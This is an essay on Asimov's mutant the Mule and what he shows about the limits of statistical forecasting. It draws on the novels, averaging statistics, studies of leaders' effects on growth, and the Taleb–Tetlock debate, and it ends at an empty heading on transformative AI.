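# The Mule in Asimov's Foundation: what one mutant shows about the limits of forecasting

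## The Mule's story and the assumption he breaks

The Mule is a character in the Foundation stories of the American science fiction writer Isaac Asimov. He is a mutant who can change what other people feel, and within a few years he uses this ability to wreck a plan meant to last a thousand years. Readers have since used his name for whatever a forecast leaves out. Whether that use is fair depends on what he does to the forecast, which Asimov describes quite specifically.

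The forecast comes from psychohistory, Asimov's fictional science, which uses statistics to predict the behaviour of very large populations, not of individuals. Asimov modelled it on the physics of gases. Nobody can track a single molecule in a box of air, but the pressure on the walls follows a simple law of volume and temperature because the molecules' separate motions average out. Gregory Benford, a novelist who continued the series in the 1990s, says in Bear, Benford and Brin's *Building on Isaac Asimov's Foundation* (1997) that Asimov treated populations as ignorant molecules slamming into one another, and that this is not a very good model for a society.

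Psychohistory has two stated conditions. The first is that the population must be large. In the prologue to *Second Foundation*, in a passage reproduced on the fan-written site TV Tropes, Asimov writes that individuals are unpredictable but that forecasts become more accurate as the mob grows, and he puts the Galaxy's population in the quintillions. The second condition, which a psychologist states in chapter 25 of the earlier novel *Foundation and Empire* (1952), is that people must not know the forecast, or they will react to it instead of to events.

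Hari Seldon, who founded the science, foresees that the Galactic Empire will fall and that thirty thousand years of barbarism will follow. The Seldon Plan is his scheme to cut the dark age to a thousand years. He sets up two colonies at opposite ends of the Galaxy. The First Foundation ("the Foundation" in the stories) is a settlement of physical scientists on the planet Terminus, and Seldon intends it to grow into the next empire. He keeps psychologists out of it so that nobody there can work out what is coming. The Second Foundation is a hidden group of psychologists who guard the Plan and correct departures from it. The Plan includes a series of Seldon Crises, turning points at which social forces leave only one workable course. Seldon recorded a message for each crisis, which plays on the proper date in the Time Vault, a room on Terminus. By the Mule's time, the Foundation has survived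 four crises in three centuries.

### How the novella came about

The Foundation's unbroken run of victories was awkward material for a storyteller. In the story before "The Mule", a gifted imperial general attacks the Foundation and fails. After that, according to the website Asimov Reviews, there was hardly any way left for the Foundation to lose. John W. Campbell, who edited the magazine *Astounding* and had worked out psychohistory with Asimov in 1941, suggested defeating it anyway, and Asimov agreed rather reluctantly.

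The evidence for Campbell's part is second-hand. A contributor to the forum thread *The one and only thing I disliked about Asimov* cites page 415 of Asimov's autobiography, *In Memory Yet Green*, for the statement that upsetting the Plan was Campbell's idea. The contributor guesses that the mutant himself was Asimov's idea, since Asimov always gave Campbell credit where he owed it, and that seems a fair guess. Asimov's short history of the series, which opens *The Foundation Trilogy*, doesn't mention Campbell's suggestion, but it gives the dates. Asimov began "The Mule" on 26 January 1945. At 50,000 words, it was the longest Foundation story up to then and his favourite of them. *Astounding* printed it in two parts in November and December, and in 1952 it became the second half of *Foundation and Empire*.

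### The plot, cause by cause

The plot depends on the Mule's power to control other people's emotions. In chapter 26 he says that he sees other minds as dials, each with a pointer at the prevailing emotion, and that he can turn the pointer where he likes and fix it there for good. Han Pritcher, a Foundation intelligence officer who hunts the Mule and ends up serving him, explains the two main uses of this power in chapter 24. The Mule makes capable enemies permanently loyal, so that his best opponents become his best generals, and he makes key leaders despair just when they have to fight. Pritcher insists that he reasons as well as ever and that only his feelings are fixed.

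The Mule's third use of his power, revealed later, is to treat intuition as an emotion and hold a mind at a level of insight that eventually kills the person. A technician he drove this way invented his one new weapon, a device that shuts down nuclear power. Controlling minds takes effort, and he prefers to do it sparingly. On crowds he uses the Visi-Sonor, an instrument of light and music that acts on the nervous system and focuses his power.

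The Mule starts with nothing, not even a strong body, so he has to rise through the people he converts. A pirate gets him a base on an asteroid, and an industrialist gets him a foothold on a planet. Further converts lead him to the warlord of Kalgan, who brings him a world and the navy he needs to attack the Foundation. Pritcher counts seven years from the start of the Mule's career to his new empire, and estimates that Seldon's Plan would have needed seven hundred more.

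The Foundation is the hardest step, because the Mule would have to win over, break or disable an extraordinary share of its ruling class. He finds a shortcut when Bayta, a woman from the Foundation, and her husband Toran come to Kalgan to find out about the new conqueror. He disguises himself as his own runaway clown, Magnifico, and manipulates Toran's feelings so that Toran rescues him. The supposed abduction gives him a pretext for war, and the journey takes him to Terminus. When the Foundation court-martials Pritcher for disobedience, the Mule is in the room as the clown, influencing the military judges, who later command squadrons. At the battle of Horleggor, twenty undamaged Foundation ships surrender on their admiral's order.

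The rulers on Terminus stay confident through all this because they assume Seldon foresaw it. In chapter 18 they gather in the Time Vault to hear him say so. His image appears at noon and puts the probability that the Plan would hold its course for its first three centuries at 94.2 per cent. He then describes a civil war that has not happened, between the Foundation's authoritarian government and the Independent Traders, a league of outlying merchant worlds. Randu, a Trader leader in the audience, admits that the Traders had planned such a war and called it off when the Mule appeared. Seldon had read the social forces correctly, but his equations did not account for the Mule. Minutes later the power fails, with the Mule's ships overhead. The mayor collapses, and when he comes round, his first word is an order to surrender.

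The travellers escape to Haven, a Trader world that is still fighting, and take their clown along. Morale fails there too, and Bayta finds that her section of a factory produces less than a quarter of what it did when she arrived. They move on to Trantor, the ruined imperial capital, where Ebling Mis, the Foundation's best psychologist, searches the old library for the location of the Second Foundation, which might still stop the Mule. The Mule also wants the location, so that he can attack first, and to get it he drives Mis's mind so hard that the effort is killing him.

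Mis finds the answer, but by then Bayta has worked out that Magnifico is the Mule. On the way to Trantor he had killed a prince by playing the Visi-Sonor, and she had caught the edge of a despair she recognized from the Time Vault and Haven. She shoots Mis before he can speak. She can do this because she is the one companion whose mind the Mule had never touched. She had liked him without any prompting, as nobody had before, and he did not want to spoil that. In the sequel, the leader of the Second Foundation catches the Mule in a moment of despair and alters his mind in turn, and he goes home to rule peaceably until he dies. He leaves no heirs because he is sterile, which is why he is called the Mule.

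### Ebling Mis's diagnosis

In chapter 25, two weeks before his death, Mis explains to Bayta and Toran how the Plan could fail. He does this by asking what Seldon had assumed.

Seldon's first assumption, the stable-society assumption, was that there would be "no fundamental change in human society over the next thousand years". Mis says that a new principle for using energy, or a perfected study of what he calls "electronic neurobiology", would have changed society enough to make Seldon's equations obsolete. He is less sure about a weapon from outside the Foundation that could withstand all the Foundation's armaments, but thinks it might also have thrown the Plan ruinously off course. The energy example was topical by the time the story was published. Asimov had begun writing it half a year before Hiroshima, and the issue of *Astounding* with the second instalment also carried, according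 to a contents list at Emory University, an anonymous article on the making of the bomb.

None of these things has happened in the story. The only new thing the Mule brought was a nuclear weapon, and Mis dismisses it as a clumsy device that an enemy could counter. In chapter 19 he was already puzzled that it kept working against the Foundation's forces, while the much weaker Traders neutralised it after one surprise and held their own in open battle. If the weapon were deciding the war, it ought to have worked against the Traders too.

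The second assumption, which Mis calls the subtler one, is "that human reaction to stimuli would remain constant." Under this constant-response assumption, people under threat will go on fearing, hoping, resisting and bargaining in the proportions they always have. Mis argues that if society had not changed and the Plan had still failed, this assumption must no longer hold. He concludes that some factor was distorting people's emotional responses, and he can think of no candidate but the Mule. When he asks whether there is a flaw in his reasoning, Bayta says there is none.

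She is being generous, because Mis argues by elimination, which works only if his list is complete and the failure was more than bad luck. By Seldon's own figure, the Plan had a nearly six per cent chance of going astray by then, and Mis says later in the same chapter that psychohistory yields only probabilities, with a margin of error that grows geometrically. His list was also incomplete, since Asimov added the condition in a later book that all the minds involved be human. Mis's reasoning is also suspect because the Mule has induced the feverish insight behind it.

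His conclusion holds because Asimov supports it with evidence from outside the argument. Pritcher has already described the power, and the Mule confirms it in chapter 26, when he no longer has anything to hide. Bayta adds evidence that does not depend on anyone's testimony, which is that defeat followed the clown and his companions from place to place. The Foundation collapsed while he was on Terminus, even though the Traders were still fighting. He then went to Haven, which collapsed while others fought on.

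The plot fits this diagnosis closely. An undamaged squadron meets an enemy and surrenders. A besieged world with working factories stops producing. Pritcher resists until he is converted, and from then on is devoted to the man he had been hunting. In each case, an ordinary stimulus produces a reaction that Seldon had no reason to expect. In an aggregate forecast, meaning a forecast of a total or an average over many people, individual oddities tend to cancel. But a large population doesn't keep the rule that links stimulus to reaction from changing. In the gas analogy, one absurdly fast molecule leaves the pressure in a room unchanged, but a change in how molecules rebound from one another would require a different gas law.

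Most summaries instead attribute psychohistory's failure to the influence of a single person. SciFi Mind's *Re-Reading Foundation and Empire by Isaac Asimov* describes its predictions as apparently failing because of one man's efforts, when broad historical factors should have outweighed anything an individual could do. Zompist's *Psychohistory* goes further, counting two individuals who derailed history within three centuries, the Mule and Seldon himself, and treats this as close to fatal for the theory. Asimov encouraged this reading. In the prologue to *Second Foundation* (1953), he wrote that the Foundation had met "the overwhelming power of a single human being", which Seldon could not foresee. But in the next sentence he identified that power as an ability to mould emotions and shape minds.

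The popular version is right that the Mule broke the Plan, but he did so by changing how people respond, not merely by being a mutant or an exceptional individual. Mis says in chapter 19 that several million mutants are born in the Galaxy every day, and Seldon's forecasts had held for three centuries despite them. The Plan also survives an exceptional individual in the first half of *Foundation and Empire*, when Bel Riose, an able and ambitious general with an imperial fleet, attacks the Foundation. Riose loses because a strong emperor cannot tolerate a strong general, so the emperor recalls him and has him arrested for treason. Everyone around Riose reacts as people in their positions always had, and the Plan holds. The Mule doesn't face these reactions, because his generals cannot turn on him and his enemies lose the will to fight.

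In the one passage where a character works out the cause of the failure, Asimov blames a change in the law governing how people respond. The Mule, whom summaries present as a strong individual, is only the source of that change, and he is not especially strong. In chapter 26 he says that he was nothing in himself and could gain power only by means of others.

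## When one person can upset a forecast about billions

Asimov's gas analogy depends on a result from elementary statistics that also shows how large a crowd must be before one person stops mattering, and when no crowd is large enough.

Suppose a number stands for each person's behaviour, such as how hard they would resist an invader. People differ, and *s* is the spread of their numbers around the average (the standard deviation). A forecaster who knows only the average will typically miss any one person by about *s*. She will do far better on the average of N people, because those who resist more than expected offset those who resist less. If the people act independently and count equally, the spread of their average is

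s / √N

The square root arises because the variances of independent errors, which are the squares of their spreads, add up. The total over N people therefore has a variance of Ns² and a spread of s√N, and dividing by N gives the average a spread of s/√N. For a million people that is a thousandth of *s*, and for the quintillion (10^18) people in Asimov's Galaxy it is a billionth. One person in that Galaxy whose behaviour lay a million spreads from normal would move the average by only a thousandth of its usual variation.

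### Where the cancelling stops

The formula assumes everyone has the same weight. If people have different shares of influence, the spread of the weighted average is *s* times the square root of the sum of the squared shares. One person with 10 per cent of the influence leaves a spread of at least 0.1*s*, however many others there are. That is a hundred million times the spread Seldon could expect from equal individuals. The Mule takes advantage of this by converting rulers. The Plan had survived powerful people such as Bel Riose because the pressures around them outweighed their private character, but those pressures do not sway a convert.

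The formula also assumes that people vary independently. If every pair of people has a correlation of ρ, the spread of the average is s√(ρ + (1 − ρ)/N), which never falls below s√ρ. A correlation of 0.01 is almost undetectable between two people, but it also leaves a spread of at least 0.1s. The Mule creates this kind of correlation when he spreads the same despair through a whole city.

| Number of people | Independent, equal weight | One person holds 10% of the influence | Every pair correlates at 0.01 |
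|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1s | 0.13s | 0.14s |
| 1 million | 0.001s | 0.1s | 0.1s |
| 1 quintillion | 0.000000001s | 0.1s | 0.1s |

Finally, the formula describes scatter around a fixed average. If everyone's response shifts by the same amount, the average shifts by that amount too, whatever the value of N. When the workers on Haven lose heart, output falls by the same percentage whether there are a hundred of them or a hundred million. A forecaster who knew about a correlation could at least widen her margin of error without changing the forecast. In the failure that Mis diagnoses, the average has shifted, so the forecast itself is wrong, and a larger population only makes her more confident in it.

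The Mule cannot reach everyone, though. If he changed the responses of a million people by one *s* each, the average over a quintillion would move by a trillionth of *s*, far less than its ordinary scatter. He would have to alter about a billion people for the change to be noticeable in an average that counts everyone equally. He can manage with far fewer converts because the people he converts are influential. His effect on the forecast therefore depends on both the altered responses and the unequal influence.

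Unequal weights have a measurable effect in real economies. Economists often assumed that a strike or a successful product at one firm would average out in the national total. In *The Granular Origins of Aggregate Fluctuations*, Xavier Gabaix (2011) considered a million equal firms, each with growth that varies by 12 per cent a year. Dividing by the square root of a million gives a variation of 0.012 per cent in their total, whereas real economies fluctuate by around 1 per cent. But firm sizes in the United States are very unequal and roughly follow Zipf's law, under which doubling a size threshold halves the number of firms above it, approximately. Gabaix proved that the variation then shrinks with the natural logarithm of the number of firms instead of its square root. For a million firms, that means dividing by about 14 instead of 1,000.

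Gabaix calculated from the 2008 sales shares of American firms that independent shocks to those firms would make national productivity growth vary by 0.63 per cent a year. Standard amplification effects raise that variation to the size of a business cycle. He also found that shocks specific to the 100 largest firms could explain about a third of the variation in American output growth. Smaller economies are more exposed. Gabaix cites an OECD estimate that Nokia alone contributed 1.6 percentage points of Finland's growth in 2000, and Di Giovanni and Levchenko (2012) showed that shocks to large firms help explain why small countries are more volatile.

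If influence in Asimov's Galaxy followed Zipf's law, the spread for a quintillion people would be roughly a fortieth of *s*, rather than a billionth. Gabaix's formula includes a random factor, so this is only an order-of-magnitude estimate. Going from a million people to a quintillion would reduce the spread only by a factor of three. Gabaix also points out that a supermarket chain does not become steadier by doubling its number of shops, because the new shops are subject to the chain's shocks. Similarly, each general the Mule converts adds to the Mule's influence instead of acting independently, as a free general would.

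### Too many Mules

A thousand-year plan could still ignore such people if they were rare enough. In his essay on Zompist, Mark Rosenfelder doubts that they are. Seldon claimed to foresee thirty thousand years in outline, and his Plan went wrong within three hundred. Rosenfelder answers defenders who call the Mule a freak of probability by comparing him to a royal flush in the first hand of poker, which may be luck but may also mean that the player is cheating. He adds that even a rare mutation has a great many chances to occur among a quintillion people.

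The arithmetic supports him on that point, because the huge population that makes Seldon's averages reliable also makes extreme individuals likely. If a mutation occurs once in 10^18 births on average, the chance of at least one case in 10^18 births is 1 − 1/e, or 63 per cent. Over a thousand years, a steady population of a quintillion people who each live about a century would have ten quintillion births, which raises the chance above 99.99 per cent. Asimov never gives the odds of the Mule's mutation, but Mis's "several million" mutants a day would come to hundreds of billions over three centuries.

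Rosenfelder counts Seldon as a second Mule because Seldon's work alone decides how long the dark age lasts. Suppose derailments happen at random and at a steady rate. At one per 300 years, there would be an average of 3.3 in a thousand-year plan, and the chance of having none is e^(−3.3), or about 4 per cent. At two per 300 years, that chance falls to about 0.1 per cent.

These figures are imprecise because one or two events are too few to estimate a rate well. A single derailment in 300 years is compatible, at the usual 95 per cent level, with a rate anywhere from one every 54 years to one every 12,000. The Plan's chance of lasting a thousand years could therefore be anywhere from almost nothing to about 92 per cent. That range includes Seldon's own estimate, since his 94.2 per cent for the first three centuries implies about 82 per cent for the full thousand years if the risk is constant.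 One Mule is therefore bad luck for Seldon but doesn't refute him. Two such events would lower the top of the range to about 45 per cent, and his estimate would fall outside it.

The estimate therefore depends heavily on whether Seldon counts, and there are reasons to leave him out. He made the forecast, so he is hardly an event the forecast missed. Rosenfelder's three centuries also begin with Seldon, which guarantees that the count includes him. The Empire had lasted 12,000 years before then. If nobody comparable appeared in that time (Asimov doesn't settle this), there were two such people in 12,300 years, and a thousand-year plan would have about an 85 per cent chance of ending before a third appeared.

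Rosenfelder has a better argument, which does not depend on a rate. If Seldon was not exceptional, because the Galaxy was ready for psychohistory and another person would have discovered it, then others could discover it again a generation later. Psychohistory does not work in a world that has psychohistorians in it, so its useful range would shrink from three hundred years to about thirty. The Second Foundation can repair the Plan, but as Rosenfelder says, that is direct action, not a successful forecast.

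### The argument about real history

The philosopher John Stuart Mill made both halves of the argument in the nineteenth century, in *A System of Logic*. He was impressed by how steady social totals are. The murder rate in a large country hardly changes from year to year, nor does the proportion of murders committed with each kind of weapon. Even the share of letters posted without an address in London and Paris stays nearly the same. Mill explained this with the same idea that is behind the averaging formula. Private motives vary in every possible way and balance out, leaving only the effect of the general state of society. He added, as Mis would have recognised, that the totals stay constant only over periods too short for those general causes to change.

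Mill did not think powerful individuals balance out in the same way. There was no second Caesar, with equal ability and opposite aims, to cancel out the first. In principle, Mill wrote, even great men would average out over fifty million years, but over the next thousand, the length of Seldon's Plan, their arrival will be "to us purely accidental." He believed they affect whether progress happens, and how fast, more than the order of its stages. He also expected individuals to matter less as civilisation grew, because the influence of past generations and of the mass of mankind would increase. On that view, Seldon's Galaxy is well suited to forecasting, since no society is larger or older.

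Peter Turchin argues in *Psychohistory and Cliodynamics* that long-range precision is impossible even without great men. Turchin works on cliodynamics, the mathematical modelling of history, and bases his objection on chaos theory, which scientists developed decades after Asimov began the series. In a chaotic system, interactions between the parts make small differences grow. If differences in the state of a society doubled every ten years (an illustrative figure), a difference of a billionth of *s* would reach the size of *s* after thirty doublings, or three centuries. The averaging formula gives the initial size of the error, but not how fast it grows.

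Turchin remarks that "we are all 'Mules'", since anyone's choices may divert history, though most people's have only slight effects. He still thinks history has patterns. Individuals can change when a peak of unrest comes and how high it is, but he expects it to come in some form. He forecast one in American political violence for around 2020. His claim is much weaker than that of Seldon, who named the crisis and the date.

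The historian Bret Devereaux thinks even that concedes too much to general laws. In ACOUP's *Fireside Friday* (2021), he says psychohistory works in fiction because the author can make it work. He objects that statistical models treat people as interchangeable, like tons of copper, when their differences do not cancel out over time. His main example is Chinggis Khan. The steppe had had horses, weapons and divided clans for some two thousand years without producing a conqueror on his scale. His nearest rival, Jamukha, was loyal to the old hierarchy of clans, which Chinggis had to break up to succeed. Devereaux also doubts that the data could support such laws. Rome is among the best-documented ancient societies, yet estimates of the population of Roman Italy run from about five million to three or four times as many.

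Chinggis Khan is strong evidence against the idea that people are interchangeable, but one case cannot show how often individuals matter, or by how much. Nobody can rerun the twelfth century without him, so measuring the effect requires many cases in which a country lost its leader for reasons unrelated to its condition.

### Leaders who died in office

In *Do Leaders Matter?*, the economists Jones and Olken (2005) tested whether leaders affect economic growth by studying those who died in office from illness or accident. Such deaths come at more or less random moments for the economy. Most other changes of leader are unsuitable for this test because a recession can bring down a government and then make its successor look good. Jones and Olken found 57 usable cases in data covering 130 countries from 1945 to 2000. For each one, they compared average growth in the five years before and after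 the death, leaving out the year it happened, and checked whether the change was unusually large for that country.

The variance of these changes in growth was 31 per cent higher than chance would produce. Growth was about as likely to fall as to rise, which makes sense if a successor may be worse or better. Jones and Olken estimated that a leader one standard deviation better than average adds about 1.5 percentage points to annual growth. The figure was 2.1 points for autocrats, and they could detect no effect for democratic leaders. Among autocrats, the effect was strong in countries without political parties and absent where parties existed.

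The result was sensitive to the growth figures. In *Is Newer Better?*, Johnson, Larson and colleagues (2009) repeated the analysis with a revised edition of the same international data. The overall effect was still significant in the basic comparison, but not when they skipped a further year or two after the death. The political pattern reversed: the effect was significant in democracies but not in autocracies. Jones and Olken replied that their findings held under a different statistical test, and when they filled gaps in the new data to keep their original sample.

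Berry and Fowler (2021), in *Leadership or luck?*, used a different method and different data, from 1876 to 2010. They included all leaders, not only those who died, and measured how closely changes in growth lined up with changes of leader. Then they shuffled the order of each country's leaders a thousand times, keeping each term at its real length. Growth matched the shuffled order better than the real one in only three of those shuffles. They estimated that differences between leaders account for about 24 per cent of the variation in growth within countries, and again that a leader who is one standard deviation better raises growth by about 1.5 percentage points a year. They found no sign of an effect in countries that had always been democracies, borderline evidence in permanent autocracies, and clear evidence in countries that had switched. They note that democracies may choose leaders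 of more similar quality, so a good leader could still matter there.

Evidence from much earlier rulers also suggests that constraints matter. Ottinger and Voigtländer (2025), in *History's Masters*, studied European monarchs from the tenth to the eighteenth century. Heirs took the throne whatever their talents, and generations of inbreeding made some of them less able for reasons unrelated to the state of the kingdom. An early version covered 331 monarchs in 13 states, according to NBER's *Do Leaders Matter?* (2021). Abler rulers had more successful states, but according to the abstract reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The Effect of European Monarchs on State Performance* (2025), this effect vanished where parliaments checked royal power.

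Together, these studies make it likely that leaders matter, and fairly likely that they matter most when they face few constraints, although the revised data leave some doubt about the second point. Identifying which leaders matter is much harder. *Leader Value Added* (Easterly and Pennings, 2020) estimated the contributions of 650 national leaders to economic growth and could distinguish only about 45 from zero. Autocrats were not over-represented among the 45, because growth in autocracies is so erratic that the ruler's effect is hard to detect.

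An effect of 1.5 points a year is large for one country, but it would not upset Seldon's forecast. Rosenfelder notes that the Empire has 25 million inhabited worlds. If each had its own ruler with an effect of that size, and the worlds were equal and independent, the spread in average growth across the Galaxy would be 1.5 divided by 5,000 (the square root of 25 million), or 0.0003 points. The effects of good and bad rulers would cancel out almost as completely as those of good and bad citizens. The Mule's effect does not cancel out in this way because he brings many worlds under his control.

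## Whether the Mule is a black swan, and how to prepare for one

The Mule is an obvious candidate for the label "black swan", since he is an unexpected individual whose influence does not average out. Nassim Taleb, a former derivatives trader, popularized the term in *The Black Swan* (2007). In its prologue, *On the Plumage of Birds*, he gives such events three attributes. They are outliers, because nothing in the past convincingly points to their possibility; they have an extreme impact; and people explain them afterwards in ways that make them look predictable.

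The Mule meets the first condition, at least for the First Foundation, which had fought plenty of warlords but none who could control emotions. He also meets the second. In chapter 1 of *Second Foundation*, his empire holds a tenth of the Galaxy's volume and a fifteenth of its population after only five years of conquest. The damage was not permanent, though. The same chapter opens with a quotation from an encyclopaedia published on Terminus in the year 1020 of the Foundation's calendar, some seven centuries after the Mule took the planet.

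Characters soon offer explanations. In chapter 25 of *Foundation and Empire*, Mis calls the matter "really so simple" and says the answer comes promptly out of the mathematics of psychohistory, which had failed to predict the Mule. In chapter 20 of *Second Foundation*, long after the Mule's death, a librarian named Homir Munn spends months in the Mule's archives and concludes that only ill health stopped the Mule and that the Second Foundation never existed. The theory is sensible but false, and a brain scan then shows that someone has tampered with Munn's mind.

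Asimov also explained the Mule after the fact, 37 years later. In the 1945 story, the Mule never knew his parents, and nobody gives a cause for his mutation. In chapter 19 of *Foundation's Edge* (1982), Asimov traces him to Gaia, a planet whose people, animals and rocks share one mind. Gaia's spokeswoman calls him an aberration. With a whole planet of such minds in the Galaxy, a stray conqueror seems less improbable. The characters discover this origin, so only Asimov was inventing an explanation after the event, which is the kind Taleb has in mind.

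### What kind of surprise he is

The label "black swan" covers failures that call for different responses. The royal flush in Rosenfelder's comparison has odds of about 1 in 650,000, but it is a rare draw from a known distribution, so a player can work out those odds before she sits down. Her calculation doesn't cover the ceiling falling on the table, but the same odds will apply again once the players find another room. If someone is slipping extra aces into the pack, the odds are wrong for every hand until he stops.

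The Traders' civil war could have ended in a way that was possible but unlikely under Seldon's equations. His message would then have described the right crisis and the wrong outcome. A comet hitting Terminus might have destroyed the Foundation, but the survivors would have gone on fearing and bargaining as people do, and a psychohistorian could have restarted the equations from the new position. The Mule is a different kind of surprise because he alters the human responses that psychohistory assumes are fixed.

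Asimov comes close to testing this in chapter 19 of *Second Foundation*. Stettin, a later ruler of Kalgan, has the Mule's old capital and title, and he too attacks the Foundation. He brings 300 ships to the decisive battle against 125. About 60 get home, and the Foundation loses eight. His chief minister explains that Stettin controls ships and guns but not minds, whereas the Mule was "beyond calculation". Stettin's crews believe that the Foundation always wins in the end, and they fight like people who expect to lose. The comparison is imperfect because the Second Foundation was interfering by then, but it supports Mis's diagnosis.

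The change of rules could have been permanent. Mis fears that the Mule's descendants might inherit his powers and reduce ordinary humans to slave labour. The Mule is sterile, so the danger from his mutation ends with him.

### Who should have seen him coming

In a footnote to a later edition, Taleb warns against looking for an objective black swan, an event that is a black swan for every observer. The attacks of 11 September 2001 were a black swan for the victims but not for the people who planned them.

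By that standard, the Mule is certainly a black swan for the First Foundation. Taleb adds that a highly expected event that doesn't happen also counts, which fits Seldon's mistaken message in the Time Vault. He also argues that surprise can cause or worsen the harm, and the Mule's fleet caught the Foundation's rulers together in one room.

The Mule knows about his own powers, but Bayta surprises him by liking him without being made to. Nothing in his experience has prepared him for that, and as a result he fails to find the Second Foundation.

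It is less clear whether the Mule was a black swan to Seldon. Seldon could not foresee the Mule, but according to Mis, he knew that his margin of error would grow and "would naturally guard as well as he could against it", which is why he created the Second Foundation. In chapter 26, Bayta tells the Mule that the First Foundation was never meant to stop his "variety of crisis". If they are right, Seldon foresaw this kind of failure but no particular instance of it. But neither of them learned this from Seldon. Mis is inferring it under the Mule's influence, and Bayta is partly expressing her faith.

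The idea is still sound, and engineers use it. In *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables*, Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo (2020) give the example of the Dutch, who build their dykes for extreme sea levels, including levels higher than any on record. The engineers don't need to know which storm will come, or when. But they can extrapolate from past floods, and they know that the threat will be water. Seldon had no earlier derailments to study, and his hidden group of psychologists, though a good defence against a mental attack, would have been little use against a physical disaster such as a comet strike.

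### The safeguard and its price

The Second Foundation works by feedback, like a thermostat, which needs no weather forecast because it measures the temperature and corrects it. If Seldon's margin of error doubled every century (Asimov gives no rate), it would be about a thousand times larger after ten centuries. If the Second Foundation brought it back to its original size every hundred years, it would never more than double.

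Correcting a plan along the way fails when an error grows too fast between corrections, and the Mule nearly moved too fast for the Second Foundation. It did not save Terminus or Haven, but fear of it helped, because the Mule halted his expansion for five years in case an enemy he could not find was waiting. Meanwhile, the Second Foundation placed an agent at his court and tampered with some of his converts, leaving their loyalty alone because he would have noticed a change in it. Its leader trapped him and altered his mind only after these preparations.

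Rosenfelder is right that such direct action gives psychohistory no scientific support. If the guardians keep correcting the course of history, the plan's success doesn't show that Seldon could predict events. But Seldon cared more about shortening the dark age than about being right, and even where his forecast fails, the guardians still need his equations to work out what to aim for.

Rosenfelder's political objection is harder to answer. In his Zompist essay, he compares the Second Foundation to a Politburo that intends to rule over people it considers inferior. Its subjects cannot confront it, argue with it or overthrow it, and it can remove their dissent and leave them happy about the loss. The Second Foundation needed the Mule's kind of power to beat him, and unlike him it can train successors. It also threatens the Plan as he did, because Seldon's equations no longer describe the reactions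 of the minds it adjusts.

Rosenfelder suggests a partial check on the Second Foundation in an alternative reading of the trilogy, which he admits makes sense of the story only after the fact. In it, psychohistory is a useful fraud, and Seldon keeps the Second Foundation ignorant of physical science so that the First Foundation can balance it. That would limit its ability to conquer by force, but it would not protect anyone's mind. Asimov provides no one to oversee the Second Foundation, although Mis warns that it is more likely to go wrong than the First because it is more complex.

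### The dispute between Taleb and Tetlock

Outside fiction, researchers disagree about how much forecasting can contribute to a safeguard of this kind. Taleb and colleagues wrote during the COVID-19 pandemic, when research groups were publishing single-number forecasts of its toll. They argue that such forecasts are useless for fat-tailed quantities, in which the largest cases dominate the total. In the standard example, the chance of exceeding a size *x* is proportional to x^(−α), and a smaller α means a fatter tail. When α is 1 or less, the distribution has no finite mean, so the average never settles, however many cases are added. Even at an α of about 1.13, an average needs some 10^14 observations to be as reliable as one from 30 observations of a bell curve.

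They would therefore study the shape of the tail and prepare for extremes instead of predicting events. For risks that multiply and threaten a whole system, they want evidence of safety before accepting the risk, and early action while it is cheap. In passing, they call "superforecasting" a masquerade, referring to the psychologist Philip Tetlock's research programme, which identifies and trains people with a talent for estimating probabilities.

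Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022), in *False Dichotomy Alert*, reply that their programme never claimed to measure extreme risks. It grew out of tournaments sponsored by American intelligence agencies, with questions that would resolve soon, about events with a 10 to 90 per cent chance of happening. Over four years and more than 400 questions, its error scores were 25 to 70 per cent lower than those of its rivals, which included a prediction market of analysts with access to classified information.

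They see forecasting and preparation as complementary. Someone has to decide how many false alarms to tolerate, and better forecasters make that choice easier. In their illustrative figures, superforecasters who catch 84 per cent of real events also raise a false alarm in 50 per cent of the cases where nothing happens, compared with 67 per cent for ordinary forecasters. They also argue that nobody has the resources to prepare for every imaginable catastrophe, so even advocates of precaution rely on unstated judgements of probability.

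Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023), in *The Probability Conflation*, deny that the two approaches are complementary when tails are fat. The chance that a loss exceeds a threshold K is a different quantity from the expected damage above K. If P_K is that chance, the expected damage is

K·P_K + ∫ P_x dx, with the integral running from K to infinity

The first term is the probability times the threshold, and the integral adds the damage beyond it. For the power law above, with α greater than 1, the sum is K·P_K × α/(α − 1). Suppose two forecasters agree on a 1 per cent chance of a war that kills more than a million people, so that K·P_K is 10,000 deaths. The expected toll from such wars is 15,000 if one forecaster uses an α of 3, and 110,000 if the other uses 1.1. Taleb and colleagues put α for wars and pandemics well below 1, where the integral is infinite. Since populations are finite, the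 expected toll in practice depends almost entirely on the worst case one is willing to consider.

Taleb is right about the mathematics, and Tetlock and colleagues hardly contest it. They agree that assessing a war with millions of deaths would require forecasts of the whole distribution, and they expect their methods to help less and less as events become rarer, with the benefit approaching zero. As of 2022, nobody had tested how far the benefit would shrink. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes a later tournament that asked 170 people, half superforecasters and half subject experts, 59 questions about long-run existential risks, and calls the results probably the best estimates available. Tetlock (2025) and four co-authors have published initial findings, but checking forecasts of such rare events could take centuries.

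Tetlock has the better argument about priorities. Taleb limits his precautions to systemic risks that multiply, and the Mule would qualify, since each convert helps him reach the next and Bayta speaks of a "source of infection". He would have been easiest to stop when he had a pirate crew and one asteroid. But he looked like any other pirate then, and the Foundation could not have attacked them all. To choose among them, it would have needed at least a rough estimate of which one was dangerous.

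Taleb would probably have told the First Foundation to stop relying on Seldon's next message for its defence and to ask what would happen if the message were wrong. If it had followed this advice, its leaders would not have gathered in one vault, and no single mayor or admiral could have surrendered a planet or a fleet. The Foundation could have taken these precautions without knowing about mind control. They would have delayed the Mule, as the Traders did by fighting on after Terminus fell, but might not have defeated him, since he could still have gone from one centre of resistance to the next.

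Tetlock would have advised asking short-range questions, such as whether the next world in the Mule's path would fight or whether an undamaged squadron would surrender, and keeping score. Forecasters who assumed normal human behaviour would have got these wrong, and a run of such errors would have been a sign that their assumption no longer held. Tetlock and colleagues ask whether an American president would have been more likely to act on pandemic warnings in 2019 from briefers with proven track records. The Foundation had such a briefer in Pritcher, who worked out from the Mule's childhood that the Mule was a mutant, but it court-martialled him.

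Nobody on Terminus could have tracked the accuracy of Seldon's own forecasts, because they stayed sealed until each crisis came. The Traders didn't know that Seldon had predicted the war they called off. Only the Second Foundation could compare the Plan with events as they happened.

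## Comparing transformative AI with the Mule

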